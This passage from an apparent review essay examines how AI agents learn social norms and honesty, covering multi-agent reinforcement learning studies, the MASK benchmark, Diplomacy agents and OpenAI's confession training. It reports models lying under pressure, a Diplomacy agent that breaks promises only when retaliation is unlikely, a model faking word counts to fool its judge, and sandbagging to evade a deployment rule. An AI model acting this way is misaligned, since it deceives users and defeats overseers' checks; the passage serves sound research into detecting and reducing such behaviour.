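This suggests that the agents had learned a norm about grey agents rather than one about free riding. The classifier's input also supports this, because it is a single image with no history, in which colour is the most reliable difference between an idler and a worker, though there are occasional other clues, such as where an agent is standing. If a norm is whatever standard a group's sanctions uphold, then the group's norm was "don't be grey", which the designers described as "don't free ride". This holds even if the recolouring agents were only being sensible,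 given that their neighbours punished grey.

A parent who sees chocolate on a child's face and accuses the child of theft will drop the accusation after learning that the chocolate came from a birthday cake, because the chocolate was only evidence of theft. The classifier can't revise its output in this way, because none of its inputs could count as an excuse.

None of the researchers' own tests of their design removed the agents' colours. A more informative test would shuffle those colours at random but leave other evidence of work in view, such as the coloured beams that agents fire to replant berries. The classifier would then need video clips instead of single images. If trained agents still zapped grey workers and spared red idlers, that would show they had learned to punish the colour grey. New agents could then be trained with shuffled colours from the start. If they learned to punish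 idlers, that would show the colours had only made the norm easier to learn. Making all the agents the same colour would reveal less. The agents would probably fail to punish idlers, but a human referee who had only the same still picture would fail too.

### Reputations

A reputation is also a kind of mark, and it can summarise conduct that the newcomer never saw, but it leaves out the reasons for the judgement. A player may have a bad reputation for refusing to help a cheat under image scoring, or for helping one under Stern Judging. A newcomer who doesn't know which rule the group uses can't tell what a bad reputation means.

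Even a newcomer that watches every deal may not learn the players' strategies, because it sees only their actions. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos study this problem in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, a work-in-progress paper from 2026. They model a population of 100 agents that play the donation game. Each agent uses one of three strategies, and an agent that intends to help fails 1% of the time.

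| What an observer sees | Agent that helps everyone | Agent that refuses everyone | Agent that helps only the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for a good partner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refusal of a good partner | Only by mistake | Yes | Only by mistake |
| Help for a bad partner | Yes | No | No |
| Refusal of a bad partner | Only by mistake | Yes | Yes |

The last row is hard for a newcomer to interpret because two different motives can produce the same refusal to help a cheat. An agent that helps only the good refuses as a sanction, while one that refuses everyone is just keeping its money. A zap is ambiguous in the same way, since it might be a punishment or an attempt to win a berry.

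The learner in this study chooses the rule for everyone else and doesn't have to follow it itself. At each step it sees a sample of interactions and picks one of 16 rules for assigning reputations. At most one of the 100 agents then changes its strategy, either at random or by imitating another agent, most likely a more successful one. The learner's reward is the level of cooperation in the population. There are 5,151 possible mixes of the three strategies, and the best rule for one mix may be useless for another.

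Pires and colleagues trained learners that saw 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 interactions per step, then tested each from every possible starting mix of agents. Learners that saw one interaction per step achieved about as much cooperation as rules picked at random. Cooperation generally rose with more observations, though not steadily, and learners that saw 1,000 could guide a wider range of populations towards helping. Yet even these did worse than permanently imposing Stern Judging or image scoring. Populations made up mainly of agents that help everyone and agents that refuse everyone did not improve however much the learner saw. Both kinds ignore reputations, so changing the rule does not change how they act.

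The model may make the observer's task harder than necessary. Its published formula for what the observer sees multiplies the overall rate of helping by the share of partners in good standing, as though donors ignored reputations. Suppose everyone helps only partners in good standing, and half the population is in good standing. A real observer would see almost only help for good partners and refusals of bad ones. The formula would make all four events in the table about equally common, which would erase the pattern that identifies these agents. If the simulations follow the formula, they understate what an observer could learn from actions.

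The experiments also assume that everyone agrees about everyone's reputation. Otherwise, an agent that refuses to cooperate with another it believes to be a cheat will look mean to an observer who thinks well of that other agent. In the model, gossip multiplies such disagreement by $e^{-T}$, where *T* is the number of rounds of gossip divided by the size of the population, so one round per agent would leave 37% of the disagreement. The experiments assume that gossip has gone on long enough to leave none.

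### An altar in the berry field

A group can avoid much of this guesswork by announcing its rules. In 2012, Hadfield and B. R. Weingast proposed that a stable social order depends on a classification institution, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, which decides which behaviour is punishable. Ordinary members do most of the punishing, and they can coordinate because everyone knows that everyone else consults the same institution.

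Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *Altared Environments*, add such an institution to a version of Allelopathic Harvest. They call it an altar, after the sacred places that may once have served as sources of rules. The altar is a three-by-three square of tiles in the middle of the map that displays the colour of berry the group is supposed to plant. Each agent has a memory slot, which starts empty and stores what the altar displays when the agent steps on it.

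The agents' tastes and the rewards for berries are the same as in the earlier version, but an agent now loses 10 points each time it is zapped. *Altared Environments* compares three conditions that differ in what the shooter gets and whether the rule is on display.

| Condition | Where the agents can find the rule | Shooter's reward for hitting a red agent | Shooter's reward for hitting any other agent |
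|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | There is no rule | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | Only in the rewards for zapping | −10 | +10 |
| Altar | In the rewards for zapping and on the altar | −10 | +10 |

Under free sanctioning, the agents never settled on a colour. In the other two conditions, more than 95% of the field was a single colour halfway through a 2,000-step episode. The groups with an altar reached that level sooner, and more of their field was one colour at every point in training that the researchers checked. They also earned more throughout. Those earnings exclude what shooters gained or lost by firing but include the penalties for being hit.

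The agents' behaviour differed more between the two conditions than the fields did. After 400 rounds of training, most agents with an altar had stopped idling and planting other colours, whereas several agents under the hidden rule still did one or the other. Wrongful zaps became rarer in both conditions. Correct zaps became more frequent with the altar, but agents under the hidden rule gradually stopped zapping. The researchers see the extra zaps as useful because agents may forget to plant once the field is uniform, and others have to keep them planting.

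It isn't clear why the altar helped. It displayed red throughout the experiment, so an agent's memory slot contained either nothing or red. An agent could do well by learning to zap whatever isn't red, without connecting this with the altar, and agents under the hidden rule could already learn that from the rewards for zapping. Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that the agents learned to link the display with those rewards. Changing the colour between episodes would test this. Agents without an altar would then have to find the new colour by trial and error, losing 10 points for each mistake, while an agent that could read the altar would zap correctly from the start. The researchers list altars with changing, conflicting or unreliable content as future work.

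The colour cue is also still present, and in this game the designers directly reward agents for acting on it. An agent that has just planted red but turned grey after eating is a legitimate target, and whoever hits it earns 10 points. The rule in force therefore concerns an agent's colour, even if the designers meant it to concern planting.

### Which chieftain to believe

Announcements can also mislead, because the group may ignore them. A law can stay on the books for decades after anyone last enforced it. Sarkar and colleagues studied a newcomer that has to find out which institution, if any, its group takes seriously.

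The newcomer runs on GPT-4 and arrives in a village called Skymeadow with the instruction to be a good citizen. The villagers follow fixed programs. They can harvest up to five kinds of fruit, and they express disapproval of each other in words. One or more chieftains announce at every step which fruit everyone should pick.

Sarkar and colleagues gave some newcomers an extra component called the normative module. Before a newcomer acts, the module estimates whether the community would criticise a given action, and whether each chieftain would. It then adjusts each chieftain's weight using the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which in its usual form starts with equal weights and cuts an adviser's weight after each error. If each error halves the weight, a chieftain who misjudges the villagers' reactions three times keeps an eighth of the original weight.

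In the first experiment, a single chieftain calls for apples, but the villagers pick something else and criticise anyone who obeys. With only one villager around, the newcomer with the module still often picked apples, and did so more often when there were more kinds of fruit to choose from. With five villagers, it stopped picking apples almost completely. A newcomer without the module kept picking many apples even though everyone criticised it. It had presumably learned from its training text that good citizens usually listen to the chief, which was not the norm in this village.

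The second experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers followed one who called for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every version. The newcomer without it often failed to settle on apples, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it. The researchers ran each version only three times.

A sample of dialogue in the paper shows that the stated reason for a norm can be a poor match for the norm itself. Chieftain Ophilia calls for apples eight times, at half-hour intervals. Each time, the villagers reply that the elders taught them to diversify the harvest, and nearly all of them pick bananas. The newcomer gives the same reason and also picks bananas, though a newcomer that believed this reason would have picked a mixture of fruit.

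Neither experiment quite proves that the newcomer had learned whom to obey, because all the villagers picked the same fruit and the newcomer could have ignored the chieftains and copied its neighbours. Knowing which chieftain has authority would be useful if she called for something new, such as plums, because the newcomer could pick them before seeing anyone else do it. Sarkar and colleagues told the agents that the village does better when everyone harvests the same crop, but did not model this benefit. They also acknowledge that they did not examine the incentives to comply or to punish.

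### Norms as shared judgement

Hadfield thinks this line of work shows that two ways of training AI models start in the wrong place. Developers commonly collect people's judgements, for instance about which of two answers is better, and train a model to match them. Others write principles into a document and train the model on that. But what people judge acceptable depends largely on institutions they share, and these keep changing. She counts both courts and ordinary arguments as institutions. An argument about a colleague who left the milk out in the office kitchen, for example, has rules, and members of the group can often predict how it will end.

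She thinks a written constitution isn't enough, because it has to use broad terms such as "due process" if it is to last. Somebody then has to settle what the terms require, which takes judges, rules about evidence and a way to decide when the judges disagree. An agent therefore needs what she calls normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it approves of. She claims a person could do this in any human community, past or present.

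After the talk, a listener asked whether individuals carry a model of these institutions in their heads, which developers could extract. Hadfield agreed that they do, but said the model goes out of date, as when expectations about masks shifted quickly during the Covid pandemic. Her position is therefore compatible with the view that an agent needs an internal model of the norm, provided that the agent keeps updating it. The classifiers of Vinitsky and colleagues would not meet this condition because they are frozen.

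An agent that can find and read the right institution still has to apply what it reads. This is easy with the altar, because the agent only has to match one colour with another. Suppose instead that the altar displays a court's ruling that a trader deceived a customer by turning the bruised side of an apple down. Another trader then advertises bruised apples with photographs of their good sides. The ruling doesn't mention photographs, so the agent can see that it may apply only by recognising that both traders led customers to believe that damaged fruit was sound. An agent that can do that already has most of the concept of deception.

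Hadfield proposes digital institutions that would classify behaviour on request, so that an AI system could get a legitimate verdict when it needs one. In her example, a robot trained to carry boxes knocks over a vase that nobody had mentioned. A human worker would walk around the vase because she can imagine what her employer and neighbours would say. A robot with access to such an institution could ask instead, but it would first have to notice that it needed to ask about the vase.

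It would also have to describe the case. If the photographing trader's software asks whether it may publish a picture of an apple, the answer will be yes, but if it asks whether it may publish a picture chosen to hide a bruise from the buyer, the answer will probably be no. To ask the second question, the software must already have recognised that what matters is what the buyer will believe.

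## Why honesty is harder to observe than cooperation

Honesty is harder to observe than cooperation because it depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will believe, and nobody can see either. Cooperation has measurable results. In the game Cleanup, clean water and regrowing apples show that enough agents did their share, and a researcher can measure both without knowing why any agent cleaned.

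Honesty depends on whether what an agent says matches what it believes or intends, but only what it says can be observed directly. If a seller says an apple is undamaged and the buyer finds a bruise, the buyer learns that the statement was false, but not whether the seller knew.

### Mistakes, lies and broken promises

Four sales at a fruit stall show how many different things can go wrong.

| What the seller says | What is going on | What the seller has done |
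|---|---|---|
| "This apple is sound" | It has a bruise that the seller hasn't noticed | Made an honest mistake |
| "This apple is sound" | It is, but the seller has taken a smear of mud for a bruise | Told a lie that happens to be true |
| "I picked it this morning" | True, but the seller says it to stop the buyer from turning the apple over | Deceived the buyer without lying |
| "I'll bring you ten tomorrow" | The seller means it, but a storm ruins the crop | Broken a promise without lying |

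An inspector who only cut apples open would blame the first seller and pass the next two.

Tests of language models' honesty often compare a model's statements with the truth rather than with its beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object that developers present such tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. They define a model as inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and as lying when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement as true. A test that ignores belief will give a higher score to a model that knows more, even if it lies just as often. *Did you lie?* (2026), which evaluates lie detectors, also instructs an AI judge to decide whether a statement is a lie by whether the assistant believes it, even when the belief is wrong.

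Promises concern what the speaker will do, so an observer can check them against later actions. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, define a broken commitment for the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate before they move:

$$BC = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{\text{msg}} \notin A_{\text{final}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *a*<sub>msg</sub> is the move a player agreed to make, and *A*<sub>final</sub> is the set of moves the player actually orders. The formula leaves out what the player believed or planned when agreeing. The researchers point out that a broken commitment can be an honest mistake, and that a player who blames a mistyped order may be lying.

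### Defining deception by what agents would do

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli proposed a definition of deception that an experimenter can apply to a program without asking what it thinks. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and test it in two small games. A signaller *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition φ when *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *T* has a false belief that φ is true, and *S* does not believe φ. In symbols:

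$$I_S(D^T) \;\wedge\; B_T(\phi) \;\wedge\; \neg\phi \;\wedge\; \neg B_S(\phi)$$

*D*<sup>T</sup> is the target's decision, *I*<sub>S</sub> means that the signaller intends to cause it, and *B* means that an agent believes the proposition.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. To test whether a signaller intends an outcome, the experimenter checks whether it would still use the same policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

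In one of the games, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller observes which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. Attacking benefits the target only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if it isn't attacked. It also gets 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating, but the target then attacks it. If it defends, it gets 2 points and avoids the attack. The target does better by treating a defence as a sign of strength, because the signaller is strong nine times out of ten.

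A weak signaller that defends is deceiving the target. The target would have attacked if it had observed a weak signaller, but it holds off as it would if it had observed a strong one, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The weak signaller defends in order to influence the target, since it would retreat and collect 3 points if the target were certain not to attack.

By the behavioural test, the signaller also doesn't believe that it is strong. It defends whatever its strength, so it isn't acting on its strength and therefore has no belief about it under the test, even though it has just observed that strength. The definition still applies because it requires only that the signaller lack the belief it gives the target.

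The definition is broader than the norm of honesty, since it also covers bluffs in games where nobody has a right to the truth. Deception is hard to observe because each test depends on what an agent would have done in a situation that didn't arise. An experimenter who controls the game can rerun it with one thing changed, but a bystander sees only a defence and no attack, and would see the same if the signaller were strong.

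Sahbane and colleagues used such reruns to train honest agents. One of their methods stops the signaller from learning to influence the target. This works in the war game, but not in their second game, where the target has to guess a number. There the signaller can earn points only by influencing the guess, so it learns nothing. The other method, called shielding, checks each candidate policy for deception in every possible setting of the game and keeps only those that pass. It found the best honest policy in both games. They warn that checking every setting might not be feasible in larger games, and that the method must start from a policy known to be safe.

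### When the truth pays

Most training signals don't include a check like this. Suppose that a false report gains a seller 1 point, that an inspector detects it with probability *p*, and that detection costs 3 points. A truthful report gains nothing. The expected gain from a false report is

$$1 - 3p$$

which is negative only when *p* is greater than one third. This is the inequality for any sanctioned norm, with the delay left out.

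Now suppose the seller makes half its sales at a counter, where the inspector catches 60% of false reports, and half by post, where she catches 10%.

| What the seller can observe | Chance of detection | Expected gain from a false report |
|---|---|---|
| That the sale is at the counter | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| That the sale is by post | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Neither | 0.35 | −0.05 |

If an inspector checks only counter sales, a selling agent is rewarded for honesty there but not in sales by post. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of sale apart will learn to tell the truth in both, while one that can will learn to tell the truth at the counter and lie by post. The second agent will look perfectly honest if the inspector tests it only at the counter.

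A higher penalty would deter lies by post only if it exceeded 10 points. Heavy penalties also punish honest mistakes, because the inspector sees only that the report was false. A seller can avoid them by saying "it may be bruised" about every apple, but then the warning doesn't help buyers tell good apples from bad ones. The seller can also learn to hide its lies. If waxing an apple takes 0.2 points off the seller's reward but cuts detection at the counter from 60% to 10%, a false report there gains 0.5 points on average instead of losing 0.8.

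Training an agent that sells apples to be honest in every situation would require checks that it can't predict from anything it observes, frequent enough that lying always lowers its expected reward. The reward would also have to depend on what the seller knew. In a simulated market, the designer controls what the seller sees and can compare its report with those observations rather than with the apple's actual condition, so the seller isn't penalized for missing a bruise it didn't notice. Even then, the seller could mislead buyers with true remarks about when it picked the fruit. To discourage this, the designer could ask each buyer to guess the apple's condition and reward the seller when the guess matches what the seller saw. Outside a simulation, an inspector rarely has access to either the seller's observations or the buyer's guess.

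### Contracts in Diplomacy

Promises are a much easier case. DeepMind researchers studied them in the board game Diplomacy (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*). Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies gain by planning together, but the rules don't bind anyone to an agreement.

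The researchers started with agents that had learned to play without communication, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They froze the agents' networks and added procedures that let the agents make deals under either of two protocols.

Under the *Mutual Proposal* protocol, two players can make only one contract, a promise of peace for the coming turn. It takes effect if both propose it. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract, and proposes peace if it estimates a higher chance of winning with the contract.

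Under the *Propose-Choose* protocol, a contract states exactly what every unit on both sides will do. Each agent can propose one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one, so a greedy proposal is likely to fail. The agents look for deals with a high Nash bargaining score, which is the product of the two sides' gains over what each could expect without the deal:

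$$(d_1 - d_1^0)(d_2 - d_2^0)$$

A deal that raises one player's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the other's by 1 scores 5, while one that raises both by 3 scores 9.

With binding contracts, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding and compared six kinds of agent.

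| Agent | What it does after making a deal | What it does after a partner breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps it | Carries on as before |
| Simple Deviator | Moves as if there were no deal | Carries on as before |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks it whenever it calculates a gain, assuming that the partner will keep it | Carries on as before |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps it | Makes no more deals with that partner |
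| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps it | Tries to reduce that partner's chance of winning |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps it until a breach looks profitable and safe, then acts like a Conditional Deviator | Carries on as before |

Simple Deviators did significantly better than the honest Baseline Negotiators they played against, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as them. Binary Negotiators removed much of the deviators' advantage or reversed it. Sanctioning Agents were more effective still, and won much more often than the deviators when they outnumbered them.

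After a breach, a Sanctioning Agent chooses the move that maximises

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where *V*<sub>i</sub> is its own chance of winning, *V*<sub>j</sub> is the deviator's, and α is 1 in the experiments. For example, it prefers a move that leaves it with a 27% chance and the deviator with 10% to one that leaves them with 30% and 25%. It gives up three points of its own chance to cost the deviator fifteen.

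### A deviator that learns when to cheat

A Conditional Deviator breaks contracts for the slightest gain, which provokes retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built the Learned Deviator, which estimates its immediate gain from a breach and how strongly the other players could retaliate. It breaks a contract only when the estimated gain is above one threshold and the estimated retaliation is below another. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing over 40,000 games for each pair, and kept the best pair.

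| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in the games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The deviator broke contracts only when its partners had little power to retaliate, so it was probably already ahead in many of those games. The figures in the last row therefore don't mean that cheating raised its chances of winning from about 14%, the rate expected by chance in a seven-player game, to over half.

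The sanctions worked, since they made this agent keep nearly all its contracts. But like the seller with a counter and a postal business, it learned to keep its word only while others can punish it. The 99.8% rate is mostly due to how often they can. An observer who counted kept contracts would have trouble telling this agent from a Baseline Negotiator, which would keep its word even on turn 82.

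Sanctions also disadvantage the agents that impose them. The researchers found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to stable, because members can gain a little by breaking deals or leaving the punishment to others. They suggest that reputations or repeated games between the same players might help.

In *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (2022), Bachrach and Kramár describe the result as more honest communication. Strictly, the study tests promise-keeping. The contract lists the permitted moves, so a partner can detect every breach from the next move. Neither protocol lets an agent make claims about the world, true or false. If a seller lies about a hidden bruise, for example, there is no next move to expose the lie. The deviators also agree to contracts by the same procedure as the Baseline Negotiators, which values a contract as if both sides will keep it. They break a contract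 only when they move, so it isn't clear that they deceive anyone when they agree to it.

### Cicero and the plan behind the message

Meta's Cicero negotiates in ordinary English when it plays Diplomacy, so it can lie as people do. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in 40 online games against people who hadn't been told which games included an AI.

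Cicero's designers tried to build honesty into the system. A planning module picks intended moves for Cicero and desired moves for its partner. A language model then writes a message to fit those moves. Cicero recalculates its plan after every message it sends or receives, and at the end of the turn it plays the moves in its latest plan.

Cicero's language model had to learn from human games, in which players often say one thing and do another. Training it on messages paired with the moves that followed would have taught it this mismatch. The researchers instead trained a separate model on games in which an automatic lie detector judged players truthful. They used that model to label every message with the moves the message implied, and trained Cicero's language model on these labels.

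Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version given the state of the game but no plan. One filter then removed messages that contradicted the plan, and caught 65% of them in a test. Another removed messages that would hurt Cicero's own prospects, even if they were true, such as one that told a player about a coming attack.

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, a member of their team had also implied that Cicero couldn't deliberately deceive, but a 2023 survey by Park and colleagues alleged that transcripts of its messages contained lies, betrayals and "premeditated deception". Park told Courthouse News that his team had found "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players".

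Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, asking the human players to mark messages they thought were lies and to record their planned moves before negotiating. They found Cicero less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans, but it still won nearly every game, mostly through tactics. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The best form of communication added only 0.2, with a margin of error that included zero. Cicero could hardly have learned much about honesty from winning if its messages made so little difference to the result.

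Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of deception. Suppose Cicero promises to leave the English Channel while planning to do so, then recalculates two messages later and stays without telling anyone. A defender can say Cicero didn't lie, because the promise matched its plan at the time. Wongkamjan and colleagues still count the broken commitment as deception, because the other player continues to rely on the promise. The charge of premeditation, by contrast, requires a message that contradicted the plan when Cicero sent it, or a plan that already included the later betrayal. Researchers can look up Cicero's current plan for each message, which is unusual. With a human player, or a language model that has no separate planner, they have to find the belief or intention in some other way.

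### Asking a language model twice

MASK asks the same model about the same fact under different conditions. Its 1,500 examples each contain a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", the correct answer, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to lie. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the six kinds of pressure include asking for made-up statistics, asking the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and testing whether it stands by a falsehood it stated earlier.

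The evaluators also ask the model the question three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the evaluators treat them as the model's belief. An AI judge then works out what the model's statement under pressure implies about the proposition, and a program compares this with the belief. If a model says in neutral conversation that the rate was 11.4%, but writes in a press statement that it was below 5%, it has lied. If it avoids the point, the evaluators record an evasion.

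Models in the main comparison lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that accuracy and honesty are separate, and that a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

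The main honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. No model gave an openly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or shown no clear belief in at least 27% of them. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

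MASK detects when a model changes its answer under pressure, but not when it gives the same false answer with and without pressure, because that answer would count as its belief. It also leaves out omissions, so the seller who talks about picking the apple that morning would pass. Nor does it check intent, relying instead on realistic scenarios that avoid obvious fiction. A model that drafts a misleading press release at a user's request may be lying to the public, or it may be doing something closer to acting.

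Researchers disagree about how to classify what a model says while playing a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests probes that try to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is role-playing. A model asked to play a flat-earther would therefore count as lying when it says the Earth is flat. This definition makes the test precise, but the test then doesn't measure whether the model is trying to mislead anyone.

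Asking a model how sure it is doesn't settle what it believes, because a model that lied in its answer could lie again about its confidence. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models both how likely an answer is to be correct and how confidently they would defend it, but cautions that such self-reports do not directly establish an internal belief.

### Rewarding the admission

OpenAI has tried to remove a model's incentive to lie when it reports on its own behavior. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a second output, a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main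 answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes sentences of other lengths and puts "(12)" and "(18)" after them to fool the judge. In its confession, it reports that it did not meet the requirement.

The judge can be fooled about confessions too, so the method relies on honesty being the easier way to score. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with a hard programming task. If an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, cheating pays. Suppose a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time. If *h* is the chance that the judge accepts a false confession and *v* is the chance that it accepts an honest one, honesty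 pays when

$$v > h$$

Here that is true when *v* is above 50%, which is plausible because a model that cheated can show how it did so. In the fruit market, a seller that told the truth gave up the 1 point it could have gained by lying, so the penalty had to make up for that. With confessions, telling the truth no longer means giving up points.

To test the idea, OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess. As worded, this seems to be a share of all responses, including the good ones. If so, and if the model misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it failed to confess 22% of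 its misbehaviour.

OpenAI attributes most of the misses to confusion, as when a model didn't realise it had made a mistake, which would make them errors rather than lies. But the training doesn't use labels of what the model did. It rewards an account that convinces the judge, which favours the truth only when the truth is easier to support with evidence. That is likely when the model reports that it miscounted sentences, but less likely when it reports a motive. In follow-up tests, Barak and colleagues found that after training, confessions apparently got worse in one area, sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Usually the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying a model that scored too well.

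Other evidence suggests that models describe their own character poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that a model's descriptions of itself fit other models about as well as they fit the model itself. Those descriptions are of general tendencies, though, while a confession is about one answer that the model has just written and can still read.

Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, as OpenAI acknowledges. A confession-trained model may still deceive the user in its main answer and then admit it in the report. The admission is useful to whoever reads the report, but the model is then honest only where a judge rewards honesty. Other techniques aim to make the answers themselves honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared several of these in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, using models that make statements they believe to be false. They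 got the best results from further training on general anti-deception data and from prompts that encourage honesty.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Showing a monitor the confession, either instead of the reasoning or alongside it, helped on some tests, but in many cases a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the reasoning. The researchers note that many of these tests don't suit confessions well because they checked for the influence of a hint or bias rather than for wrongdoing. They also point out that a confession follows a fixed form. A model might answer every question on the form honestly and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

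## Whether learned norms carry over to new partners and situations

Training can reward behaviour only in the situations it includes, so an agent that has learned to clean one river may do nothing for a shared well. This limit matters most for the view that an agent can act on a norm without representing it, because a habit and a concept of the norm produce the same behaviour in training. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the partner or the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as the norm requires.

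### Five things to change

| What changes | Example | What a habit would probably do | What an agent that represents the norm would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partners | Strangers arrive, and some of them never clean | Carry on with its routine | Do its share and react to those who don't |
| The setting, but not the norm | The group moves to a village with a shared well | Ignore the well | Help to maintain the well |
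| The norm, but not the setting | A new group wants the river left alone while fish spawn | Clean anyway | Stop, once it has seen what the group disapproves of |
| The monitoring | Fog hides who is working | Keep cleaning | It depends on why the agent complies |
| The network | Researchers disable the signal that tracks whether the agent has done its share | Nothing new, as there is no such signal to disable | Stop doing its share, though it can still clean and pick apples |

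No single test can show whether an agent has learned a general norm. An agent can cope with many kinds of unfamiliar partner by following a simple rule such as "clean when others clean". An agent that ignores the well may never have learned to recognise wells, so the test doesn't show whether it has the concept behind the norm. An agent that adapts to a new norm may just be copying its neighbours.

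Testing whether an agent follows a norm when unobserved mostly measures motive, which makes this the easiest test to misread. In the Diplomacy study by Kramár and colleagues, the Learned Deviator could pick safe moments to break its contracts only because it had an exact record of what each one allowed. An agent that misbehaves when unobserved may therefore still represent the norm. An agent that behaves well may be following a habit, which doesn't depend on observers, without representing the norm.

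The fifth test is the only one that examines the agent's internal workings. It is needed because behaving like a human doesn't imply having equivalent cognition, as Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*.

### Trained agents among strangers

Most research has tested whether norms carry over to new partners. Agents that train together can overfit to one another, learning their partners' quirks instead of anything general. *Melting Pot 2.0* warns that researchers who don't test for this may wrongly think they have made progress.

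Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built the original version of the test in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Agents train in one of 21 games with unlimited practice. The researchers then switch learning off and put them in the same game with a "background population" of agents they have never met. In visitor scenarios, the background agents are the majority, so a trained agent has to fit in with their conventions. In resident scenarios, the trained agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few background agents join. In a third kind of scenario, copies of one agent fill every place in the game, to test what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

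Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, each for a billion steps. They also trained "prosocial" versions, which shared all rewards equally during training. In Stag Hunt, where hunting the stag earns a reward only if others join in, two of the three prosocial versions did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. With unfamiliar partners, those two scored much closer to an agent that acts at random. The researchers explain that these agents had met only cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

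On this explanation, the prosocial agents' cooperation did carry over to strangers, even those who didn't cooperate in return. The agents lacked the conditional part of the norm, which is to cooperate only with those who cooperate. The score includes only the trained agents' earnings, so generosity to a stranger counts as a loss. When Leibo and colleagues also measured the strangers' earnings, they found that strangers usually did better with prosocial partners.

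In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. The researchers concluded that to do well across the whole collection, agents would need to be able to switch between selfishness and generosity as the situation requires.

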